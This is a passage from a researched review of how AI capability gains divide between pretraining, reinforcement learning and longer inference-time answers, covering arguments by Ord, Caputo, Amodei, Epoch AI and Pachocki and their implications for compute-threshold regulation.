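1. Start with a neural network that takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. AlphaGo Zero's network began with random parameters.
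2. Amplify it by adding a search procedure, which runs the network thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies. Have two copies of this stronger player play 25,000 games against each other.
3. Distil the results. Adjust the network so that its immediate suggestions come closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates come closer to how the games actually ended.
4. Repeat with the improved network, which also makes the search better.

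After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours, it could beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. (Ord originally gave 4.9 million games, which Forethought's web edition of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) corrects.) Its final rating was 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and the best humans were in the low 3,000s.

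Without any search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, roughly that of a professional. Ord stressed how much ability training had put into the network. But at that rating, AlphaGo Zero would have lost to AlphaGo Lee, and it still needed search during play to be clearly superhuman. If language models followed the same path, they would improve at every level of spending, but the best performance could still be expensive.

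For a language model, the developer would let it reason at length, train a new version to give the resulting answers without the long reasoning, and repeat. Each round might take far less time than a pretraining run. Ord thought this could lead to very fast progress, and even count as a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems use their improved abilities to improve themselves further.

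In the interview, Ord put the chance that this exact procedure would work at perhaps 10%, though he thought there was a substantial chance that something similar would. Progress might stop after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model or too much time. Most tasks also lack the clear winner that a game of Go has. Ord's example was writing persuasive emails to a regulator, where a developer cannot send 10,000 of them to find out which ones work.

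This kind of progress could remain hidden inside a company. Inference during training counts towards the EU AI Act's compute threshold, but Ord noted that models above it need oversight only once a company puts them on the EU market. A developer could therefore go through many rounds before officials or the public saw the result, so they would have less time to prepare and the eventual release would be more of a shock. Ord wanted governments to require companies to disclose what their internal models can do and how they plan to improve them.

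### How Ord's position changed during 2025

Ord told 80,000 Hours that he had written the February paper in a week. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, published a revised version in October. Ord kept the structure of the argument but made several of the claims more cautious. GovAI's technical reports go through extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

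| Subject | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on governance by training-compute thresholds | Would "derail" it | Would "potentially undermine" it |
| What to do about thresholds | Possible repairs, all with serious problems | No need to abandon them; the most capable models probably still use a lot of compute |
| Stolen and open weights | Less valuable | "Somewhat" less valuable, except for misuse that needs only a few tasks |
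| Level at which pretraining might stall | About GPT-4 | About GPT-5 |
| Repeated amplification and distillation | Might lead to "explosive growth" in capabilities | Might lead to "more rapid growth"; no developer seems to have made it work for language models |

The forecast was still that pretraining would level off, but the level at which it was expected to do so rose from GPT-4's to GPT-5's. This is a reason to be careful with any claim that pretraining has levelled off for good.

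Both versions state that many methods of scaling inference at deployment reach a plateau, after which more compute does not help. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Raising the plateau takes research, but Ord thought developers were making quick progress. OpenAI had shown o3's performance still improving at 10,000 times the compute used by o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

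Elsewhere Ord became more confident that the costs would fall on deployment. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (3 October), he attributed between 63% and 92% of one reasoning model's improvement on three benchmarks to longer answers. Later that month he estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Developers had managed such increases because they started from very little, but he expected that to end soon, leaving longer answers as the main way to turn compute into better results. He concluded that this "lengthens timelines", meaning that very powerful AI would arrive later than people had thought, whereas repeated amplification and distillation could bring it sooner.

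### Laws that look for large training runs

Caputo (2025) shared Ord's view that policy depended too heavily on pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a working draft from the same Oxford initiative, Caputo claimed that "nearly every major regulation in force or in draft" assumed that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities. This assumption had made regulation simpler, because officials could predict roughly when more capable models would arrive and concentrate on the few companies able to build them.

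Caputo's evidence is strongest for the EU AI Act and American policy. The Act lets the European Commission designate a model on grounds other than compute, but he argued that officials with limited staff would still rely on the threshold and on knowing who the leading companies were. In the United States, Donald Trump had just revoked the executive order that contained a threshold, but chip export controls remained. The British government had only promised a bill, and most Chinese rules covered particular uses of AI, such as recommendation algorithms. So "nearly every major regulation" is a strong phrase for mostly a European law and some American measures, even if those mattered most to leading developers.

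His main new idea was the "pretraining frontier", the highest level of general ability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. If the leaders get stuck there, others catch up. The leaders also stop buying so many chips for ever larger runs, which makes chips cheaper for newcomers. Regulators would then have to watch many companies trying different methods, instead of a few companies doing roughly the same thing on a larger scale each year.

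The prediction about chips is hard to reconcile with Ord's account, in which long answers need a lot of them. Caputo acknowledged this, saying that chips for inference might become the new bottleneck and keep large companies ahead. He also expected those companies to look for new forms of scaling in which their resources gave them an advantage, so the frontier could be crowded only temporarily.

He also described two futures in which the existing rules would keep working. Progress might stall, leaving regulators with few new models to worry about, or developers might overcome the shortage of data and return to scaling up pretraining. By September 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), governance researchers were coming to see training-compute thresholds as useful for initial screening but insufficient on their own.

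### What the claims predict

Many of Ord's claims are hard to test because they are conditional. If the best models turn out to be cheap to run, he may still have been right about what happens when developers scale up inference at deployment, because they may have used the compute for training instead. Comparing a new model with its predecessor on answers of the same length would help show which happened. If the new model does better, its training has improved it, but if it does better only when it writes much longer answers, the gain comes from extra inference, which users pay for.

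| Claim | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining has stopped driving progress | Much larger base models bring only small gains | A larger base model clearly does better with similar post-training and answers of the same length |
| Advanced AI becomes expensive to run | The cost per task of the best results rises by factors of ten, sometimes above human wages | New abilities are cheap enough for wide use on the day of release |
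| Weights matter less | Few people without large numbers of chips can make good use of strong open-weight models | Small firms and individuals run such models cheaply |
| Access becomes less equal | People who pay more get increasingly better results | A cheap subscription still buys nearly the best performance |
| Computing and the industry spread out | More developers reach the frontier, and new capacity goes to many sites | The same few companies lead and keep building larger single sites |
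| Training absorbs the gains from inference | Models improve quickly even with short answers, and companies hold much stronger models than they release | Improvements disappear when models answer without reasoning |
| Regulation loses track of the important models | Highly capable models appear below the thresholds | The most capable models remain above them |

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion from February 2026, Ord expected only a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and could afford another tenfold increase after that. Scores might also keep rising on benchmarks that ignore cost, such as METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, because developers can pay for more inference. Rising scores would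 therefore count against his view only if the cost of achieving them had not also risen steeply.

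## Two rival views: scaling with a new stage, and a gain that runs out

Ord and Caputo thought one period of AI development was ending and another beginning, but other observers saw less of a break. Some held that developers were still scaling up training and had only added a stage to it. Others agreed that reinforcement learning had produced a large gain, but expected progress to slow within a year or two, because developers could increase the compute for it rapidly only while the amount was small.

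### A second stage of training

Amodei argued for continuity in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), published a week after DeepSeek released R1. He wrote the essay to defend American limits on chip sales to China, and as head of Anthropic he competed with DeepSeek, but most of his argument rests on a general account of how AI improves.

Amodei began with the usual logarithmic curve. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40%, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. Better algorithms and chips shift the curve, so a developer who doubles efficiency can reach 40% for $5 million. Amodei guessed that such improvements made training about four times as efficient each year. Companies put the savings into training a better model rather than spending less, because a better model is worth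 so much to them.

Occasionally, developers change what they scale up. From 2020 to 2023, they mainly scaled up pretraining. In 2024 they added a second stage, reinforcement learning, which starts from a pretrained model and has its own scaling curve. Everyone was still near the start of this curve, where raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Companies were already working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

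This let Amodei explain R1 without a break in the trend. He called early 2025 a "crossover point", when several companies could build good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. He expected it to pass quickly as the second stage became expensive. He thought the low cost of DeepSeek-V3, the pretrained model behind R1, was also on trend. A year of progress should make a model about four times cheaper to train, and he estimated that V3 was weaker than the best American models by another factor of two, so it should have cost about an eighth as much as those models had a year earlier. He still expected AI that surpassed almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

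Nearly all of these prices are for training. Amodei pointed out that better training also makes models cheaper to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks, and cost users about a tenth as much. But he did not estimate how much long chains of thought would add to the cost of an answer, the cost that most concerned Ord.

### Why more inference need not mean less training

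Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects where continued scaling would lead. Training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest models of 2030 would take about 10^29 FLOP to train, a thousand times as much as the leading models of 2025. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would need more than 3,000 years to do this. In August 2024, before o1-preview, Epoch AI had judged a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030, so a year of reasoning models had hardly changed its outlook.

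This is partly a matter of accounting, because reinforcement learning compute is also training compute. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as it did for pretraining, the total doubles. At fourfold growth a year, training compute doubles every six months anyway, so the new stage moves the projection by only half a year. Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of human-written text, since a model can generate a vast number of tokens while working on a fairly small set of problems.

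A more serious worry is that long answers might use up the chips that developers need for training. Epoch AI replied that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other, because a better-trained model needs less inference to do the same work. On the evidence it had, using ten times the training compute cut inference compute by roughly a factor of ten. A company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then use 10 for each and get the same results with 20 units instead of 101.

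The split between training and inference doesn't depend much on the exact rate at which one can replace the other. Suppose that increasing training compute by k factors of ten reduces inference compute by one factor of ten. The total is then lowest when inference gets k times as much compute as training. Even if k is 5, training gets a sixth of the total, close to the 20% that Epoch AI gives. Companies' reported spending and energy use suggested that inference had taken 60% to 80%. If the shares stay roughly stable, a company that acquires ten times as many chips will use about ten times as much compute for both.

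The argument assumes that the same company pays for both training and inference. The developer of an open-weight model pays for training but leaves inference to its users, so it has less reason to economise on inference. Epoch AI set this case aside because open models tend to lag behind the best ones, but the case matters for scenarios about how capabilities spread. Developers could also reach a point where more training no longer reduces the inference compute a model needs.

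Epoch AI also disagreed with Ord about GPT-4.5, which he had cited as evidence that larger pretraining runs were disappointing. GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on PhD-level science questions and 26% higher on difficult school mathematics. Across many models, a tenfold increase in training compute had recently come with gains of about 14% and 19% on the same tests. By that standard, GPT-4.5 did about as well as people should have expected, although they had hoped for more.

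If Epoch AI is right, scenarios based on total compute need only small changes. Writers have to count all training, not just pretraining, but their dates for the largest runs still hold, as does their expectation that only a few developers can afford them. Their estimates of what a model can do at a given level of compute are less secure. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o to a major algorithmic innovation rather than a lot more training compute. Scharre's effective compute includes algorithmic progress, but only as a smooth average. A scenario built on it could predict the capabilities of 2030 correctly and still fail to predict those of late 2024.

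### Creating an ability and eliciting it

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offered a different argument for continuity in November 2026. He described pretraining as building a compressor, since a system that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Pretraining creates abilities that nobody can predict in detail. Developers then elicit these abilities, meaning they get the model to use them, through prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

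Pachocki supported this with the order of events. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. GPT-4 could use a chain of thought well, which led OpenAI to train models specifically to do so. In his account, reasoning models depended on an ability that pretraining had already produced.

He proposed that companies track progress by the log-perplexity of their pretrained models and agree on limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor what the models do. His proposal supports scenarios that focus on pretraining, but only partly supports counting FLOP, because better algorithms also lower log-perplexity. Pachocki attributed OpenAI's rapid pretraining gains in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute.

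He acknowledged that reasoning in a chain of thought makes a model far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concluded that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

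Pachocki could reply that the earlier base models had abilities that OpenAI had not yet learned to elicit. But then log-perplexity would have been a poor guide to which models mattered during those years. The claim also needs a test, because one can call any new ability latent after it appears. If a base model already solves a problem in a few attempts out of a thousand, it makes sense to say that reinforcement learning elicited the solution, but the case is much weaker if the base model never solves it.

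### How long a small stage can grow quickly

Epoch AI also published one of the clearest arguments that the gains from reasoning training would slow, *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025). It starts from OpenAI's statement that o3, which followed o1 by about four months, was trained with ten times as much compute. This figure almost certainly referred to reinforcement learning alone.

1. At ten times every four months, reinforcement learning compute grows a thousandfold in a year.
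2. Total training compute at the frontier grows about fourfold a year, so the gap between the two shrinks by a factor of 250 a year.
3. Reinforcement learning can't use more than the total. Once it catches up, it can grow only about fourfold a year as well.

The date depends on how much compute reinforcement learning started with. OpenAI published no figure for o1, so Epoch AI used R1 instead and estimated its reinforcement learning at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20% of the compute for pretraining DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* (2025) puts the cost of that reinforcement learning at around $1 million, while leading companies often spend tens of millions on pretraining a model. The largest training runs exceeded 10^26 FLOP, which is about 170 times the estimate for R1. If reinforcement learning compute grew by a factor of 250 a year, it would close that gap in 11 months.

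The estimate for R1 may be too high. It assumes the model generated about two trillion tokens, but the training details DeepSeek published later imply at most about a tenth of that for R1-Zero. Starting ten times lower would delay the meeting point by only five months, so the argument still holds.

Some developers used far less compute for reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much for it as for pretraining, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 0.01%. Both models had first learned from examples written by other reasoning models, so they show how little compute a follower needs to copy the method but are weak evidence of how much a leading developer needs.

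After reinforcement learning catches up, progress from it should slow but not stop. If each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, the pace falls to a fifth, from three such gains a year to 0.6.

Ord made a similar argument about cost. Suppose that reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute and increases tenfold each time:

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, with pretraining as 1 | Increase in the total from the latest tenfold step |
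|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 × |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 × |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 × |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 × |

The first tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute add little to the total cost of training, but later ones multiply it by nearly ten. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased this compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost. Another millionfold increase would make training a million times more expensive.

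Ord also estimated that matching one step between GPT generations would take this second millionfold increase. By earlier estimates, such a step is equivalent to using about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Ord judged from the slopes on OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so the increase required is 1,000,000 times rather than 1,000.

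Epoch AI replied that this was too much to conclude from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one study, at much smaller scales, an improved method had more than twice the slope of group relative policy optimization, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If developers doubled the slope Ord assumed, his millionfold increase would fall to a thousandfold, which would be expensive but not absurd.

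In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI acknowledged that its prediction could be wrong in either direction. Developers might run out of suitable problems, or find that skills learned on mathematics and code do not carry over to work that is harder to check. But most of the progress might have come from better data and algorithms, in which case it could continue after compute growth slows. The return of pretraining gains in 2026 makes the prediction harder to test, because models could keep improving quickly even if reinforcement learning contributes less.

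### How much a model learns from each token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord gave another reason to expect diminishing gains. He compared how many bits of information each kind of training offers. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so identifying the next one takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely. Once a model has learned how common each token is, seeing the next one provides about 11 bits. Later in training, the model can use the context to predict the next token so well that seeing it provides only about 3 bits.

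In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail marking, the model writes a whole answer and then learns only whether it was right, which is at most one bit of information. It averages a full bit per answer only if it succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate the average is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08.

| Kind of training | Tokens before the model learns the result | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
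| Pretraining, for most of the run | 1 | About 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on hard mathematics | 10,000 | At most 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning on long software tasks | 1,000,000 | At most 0.000001 |

A token takes only a third more compute in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, so comparing them per FLOP instead of per token gives much the same result. Pretraining offers tens of thousands of times as much information as the mathematics problems, and millions of times as much as the software tasks. Ord based his guess of a million tokens on METR's tests of o3, using tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Longer tasks would widen the gap, because a model that learns only whether a month-long project succeeded gets one bit of information for a month of work.

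These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. A developer can give partial credit, which provides the model with more than one bit, although Ord doubted that it could use more than a few. He also noted that bits differ in value. Whether an answer was correct always matters to the task, while much of pretraining goes into predicting details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

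R1-Zero shows how much this last point matters. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, which gave it at most about 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, less than a megabyte. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 3 bits per token, offered about 4.4 × 10^13 bits, about eight million times as many. R1-Zero's large gains on the AIME from so little information are easiest to explain if pretraining had already created much of the ability, as both Guo and colleagues and Pachocki thought.

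Ord's explanation was that reinforcement learning gives depth without breadth. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. By contrast, pretraining taught language models about thousands of subjects their developers had not chosen, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities the developers did not know about. Ord expected fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning took over, so he thought rising benchmark scores would mean less than they used to.

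Like Ord, Pachocki thought that surprising abilities came mainly from pretraining, but the two disagreed about how much pretraining could still improve models. Ord wrote in 2025 that developers had made "markedly little progress" in scaling it up since GPT-4, while Pachocki reported a steep improvement a year later.

If Ord was right about pretraining, the rising cost of reinforcement learning leads to the lasting break he predicted. Epoch AI instead expected a return to the usual growth of training compute.

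### Five questions that divide the three views

The most important question is where the gains come from, because the answers to the others largely follow from it. The two views could also be right about different years, since a burst of reinforcement learning in 2025 could be followed by a return to pretraining in 2026. Not everyone who holds these views has addressed every question, so some of these answers are inferred from their arguments.

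| Question | A lasting break | Scaling with a new stage | A gain that runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the gains come from? | Mostly longer answers, after pretraining levelled off | Pretraining, and a new stage of training that builds on it | A rapid increase in reinforcement learning from a tiny base |
| Do training-compute thresholds still find the models that matter? | Less reliably, because users can add ability after training | Yes, if they count all training compute | They may miss some models during the cheap phase, but fewer after it |
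| Does advanced AI stay expensive to run? | Yes, for the best performance | No, because better training reduces the inference each task needs | Only if developers turn to longer answers when reinforcement learning slows |
| Do capabilities spread faster? | More developers can compete, but fewer users can afford the best results | Briefly, until the new stage becomes expensive | Yes at first, and followers may keep catching up if the leaders slow down |
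| Could scenario writers have foreseen the shift? | Only by doubting that pretraining would keep delivering | Largely, since total compute stayed on trend | They could have calculated the slowdown once the method existed, but hardly the breakthrough itself |

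## Where the gains came from: pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer answers

A developer can raise a model's score with more pretraining, more reinforcement learning or longer answers. Since 2024 developers have often changed all three between releases and published few details, so outside researchers have had to infer what each change contributed from benchmark scores, token counts and estimates of training compute. Judging by their work, reinforcement learning and longer answers probably account for most of the progress up to late 2025, while pretraining seems to have mattered much more in 2026.

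### How much training a longer answer can replace

By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. Evidence for such exchange rates predates reasoning models. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) studied five ways to use more of one kind of compute and less of the other, and estimated how much training compute extra inference could save on different kinds of task. A developer can change the ratio of parameters to training data, prune the model by deleting weights that matter little, add a search procedure like AlphaGo Zero's, generate many answers and pick one, or ask for a chain of thought.

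| Kind of task | Extra inference per answer | Training compute saved | Value of ten times the inference, in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or skills | 10 to 100 × | About 10 × | 3 to 10 × |
| Tasks with several steps of reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 × | About 100 × | 5 to 10 × |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and failed attempts do no harm | 100,000 to 1,000,000 × | 1,000 to 10,000 × | 3 to 6 × |

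The last column follows from the other two. If 100 times the inference compute can replace a factor of ten in training compute, then ten times the inference compute can replace a factor of about three, the square root of ten.

Extra inference compute can replace only a limited amount of training compute, and the limit depends on how easily answers can be checked. When checking was difficult, generating many answers cut training compute by at most a factor of ten and took about 28 times as much inference compute. The same technique kept working up to a million times the inference compute when answers could easily be checked automatically, and it cut training compute by a factor of a thousand. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining techniques could usually cut training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because many of them help in the same way.

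The rate at which search can replace training also changes with the model's ability. In experiments with the board game Hex, weak players needed about 40 times the search to make up for having a tenth of the training. Strong players needed only 13 times the search to make up for having one-fortieth of the training. Near perfect play, neither search nor training could replace the other.

Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for how far the trade could go with chain of thought, the technique reasoning models depend on. They expected companies to sell versions of their models that used little inference and to keep the expensive ones for themselves or a few customers. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released o1-preview in ChatGPT.

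Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the trade more directly in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, published a month before o1-preview. They gave one of Google's smaller PaLM 2 models extra inference compute on competition mathematics problems. The model either revised its answer repeatedly or searched among partial solutions, with a second model scoring the steps. Choosing the method by problem difficulty matched the results of picking the best of many attempts, with about a quarter of the compute.

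They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, keeping total compute equal. The small model often did better on easy and medium problems, but the larger one did better on the hardest, because extra attempts help little when a model almost never gets near a solution. The larger model also became a better choice as the number of questions grew, because it had to be pretrained only once.

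Neither study used models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Such training lets a model make good use of far more tokens, so the old exchange rates might have become much too low, but a recent estimate is close to them. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed for the same score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300.

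Ruiloba Portilla called this difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. With this correction, ten times the inference is worth about seven times the training, rather than about five. Both values lie within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for ordinary language tasks.

Even this agreement is rough, for two reasons. First, Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens rather than FLOP. A model pretrained with ten times the compute usually has about three times the parameters, so a smaller model that generates 14 times as many tokens might use only four or five times as much compute as the larger one. Second, he compared the best models in each group, which came from different developers at different times. Models with more training compute tend to be newer, and some of their advantage may come from better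 methods.

OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them together. Training the larger one took nine times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model generally scored higher at a given number of tokens, but the benefit of extra tokens varied a lot between tests. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens.

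*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this unevenness. It treats an answer as a partly random path through a network of learned skills. From this it derives the logarithmic pattern on OpenAI's charts, and also that the best way to use inference depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model. If the theory is right, an exchange rate is only an average over tasks, and scenario writers should be careful about applying it to models very different from those it was estimated on.

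### Dividing the gain from a reasoning model

An exchange rate gives the value of longer answers from a particular model, but it doesn't show how much of a reasoning model's improvement came from longer answers and how much came from training it to write them.

Epoch AI estimated both in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It expressed o1's lead over GPT-4o as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which OpenAI would have had to increase GPT-4o's pretraining to get the same score:

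1. Plot the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pretraining compute, and fit an S-shaped curve.
2. Find the point on the curve with o1's score, and read off the compute.
3. Divide by the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o.

On GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about 9. Across this test and two sets of mathematics problems, the estimates for early reasoning models were mostly around 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to make each model, so it produced a much larger gain for its compute than additional pretraining would have.

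To separate the effects of reasoning training and longer answers, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic's later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. Epoch AI assumed that the later model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet without extended thinking came from the training, and the further gain with extended thinking came from longer answers. The two contributed about equally, so if the total gain is a factor of ten, each contributed a factor of about three, since the factors multiply.

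But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the gain that Epoch AI assigned to training came with longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied the tokens by another 10 to 20. Since this gave a threefold gain, using ten times the tokens was equivalent to roughly 2.4 to 3.2 times the pretraining, around the bottom of the range from 2023.

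Epoch AI considered these estimates very uncertain. For Claude, the individual results ranged from 1 to 100. Few models had both published scores and known training compute. Some models' training data might have included the test questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have differed from its predecessor in other ways. The curve also ignores other algorithmic progress, so the estimated gain could be too low.

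Ord's split gave longer answers a much larger share, between 63% and 92% depending on the benchmark. He divided the improvement in score into a part that appears when the trained model keeps its answers short and a part that appears only when it reasons at length. Some of the disagreement with Epoch AI comes from the units. Suppose reasoning training takes a model from 20% to 30% on a test, and longer answers take it from 30% to 60%. Longer answers then account for three-quarters of the points gained. But scores rise fastest in the middle of an S-shaped curve, so matching the second gain through pretraining might take no larger a multiple of compute than matching the first, and the split measured in equivalent compute could be even.

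A more basic problem is that the contributions of reasoning training and longer answers depend on each other. Reasoning training is valuable largely because it lets a model use long answers well. To separate the two properly, a researcher would also have to test the old model with as many tokens as the new one, and the old model may not be able to use them well. Any further gain from long answers after reasoning training is partly a result of that training, so calling it a gain from inference understates what the training contributed.

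Comparisons between published models also reflect changes in the base model, other post-training and test settings. The share of the gains measured for each source in one generation of models may not hold for the next, because developers can train new models on the long answers of earlier ones.

These objections don't refute Ord's narrower claim, since users of that reasoning model did have to let it write long answers to get most of its advantage. They do weaken his broader claim that inference would remain the main source of progress, because he needed evidence from several generations of models to support it.

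Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests with answers that are easy to mark. Epoch AI compared pairs of models and found that reasoning gave essentially no benefit on about 10% of the benchmarks, and a gain of more than five percentage points on most of the rest. Reasoning models did little better than other models at guessing where a photograph was taken or at creative writing. Benchmarks mostly test closed questions, which also suit reinforcement learning, so they probably make the gains look broader than they are.

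### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what its base model could already do, pretraining limits how much reinforcement learning can improve it. Pachocki's account of eliciting latent abilities implies something like this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They gave base models and their reasoning counterparts many attempts at each problem, and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Researchers call this score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

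Pass@k mostly measures reliability when the model gets one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts it measures which problems the model can solve at all. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try will usually fail the first time, but has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries.

The reasoning models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. So reinforcement learning had made correct answers more likely on problems the base models could sometimes solve, but had also left the reasoning models unable to solve a few of those problems. The pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could teach a model to solve new problems.

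Critics questioned both the measure and the amount of training. A model that tries a mathematics problem hundreds of times will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave credit only when the chain of thought was also correct. On that measure, the reasoning models kept an advantage over base models even with many attempts.

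Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, continued reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of problems. *ProRL* reports that the resulting model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve regardless of the number of attempts. This shows that longer training can extend what a model is able to solve. But the starting model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and had already been trained on R1's answers, so the result doesn't show how far longer training extends what the largest models can solve.

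The experiments by Yue and colleagues mostly used small open-weight models and modest amounts of reinforcement learning. Together with the replies, they suggest that short training runs chiefly improve reliability, and that longer and more varied runs can add some new abilities. This fits R1-Zero's large gains from little training. It gives less support to Ord's view that progress had come to depend mainly on longer answers, because greater reliability helps a lot even when answers stay short. For example, a model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten in 35% of its attempts, and raising its accuracy to 99% per step increases that to 90%.

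Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied how the returns level off, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and called their best training method ScaleRL. They found that performance on unseen problems of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

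Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that delivers half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, increasing compute from C_mid to ten times C_mid raises the gain from 50% to 91% of the possible total, and another tenfold increase raises it only to 99%.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000 hours. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, but many others only helped the model approach it with less compute. A larger model also had a higher ceiling.

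On this evidence, the straight lines on OpenAI's charts are probably the middle part of such a curve. That supports the view that the gains from reinforcement learning run out, but the ceiling is specific to one model, one method and one set of problems. A developer can start a new curve with harder problems or a better base model. Reinforcement learning may therefore stop producing gains on each base model and still contribute to progress for years, as long as pretraining also improves.

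### What larger budgets bought in 2026

The broadest study of inference so far is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. It tested three generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, often far more than usual. When the text grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs it was told whether each one was right.

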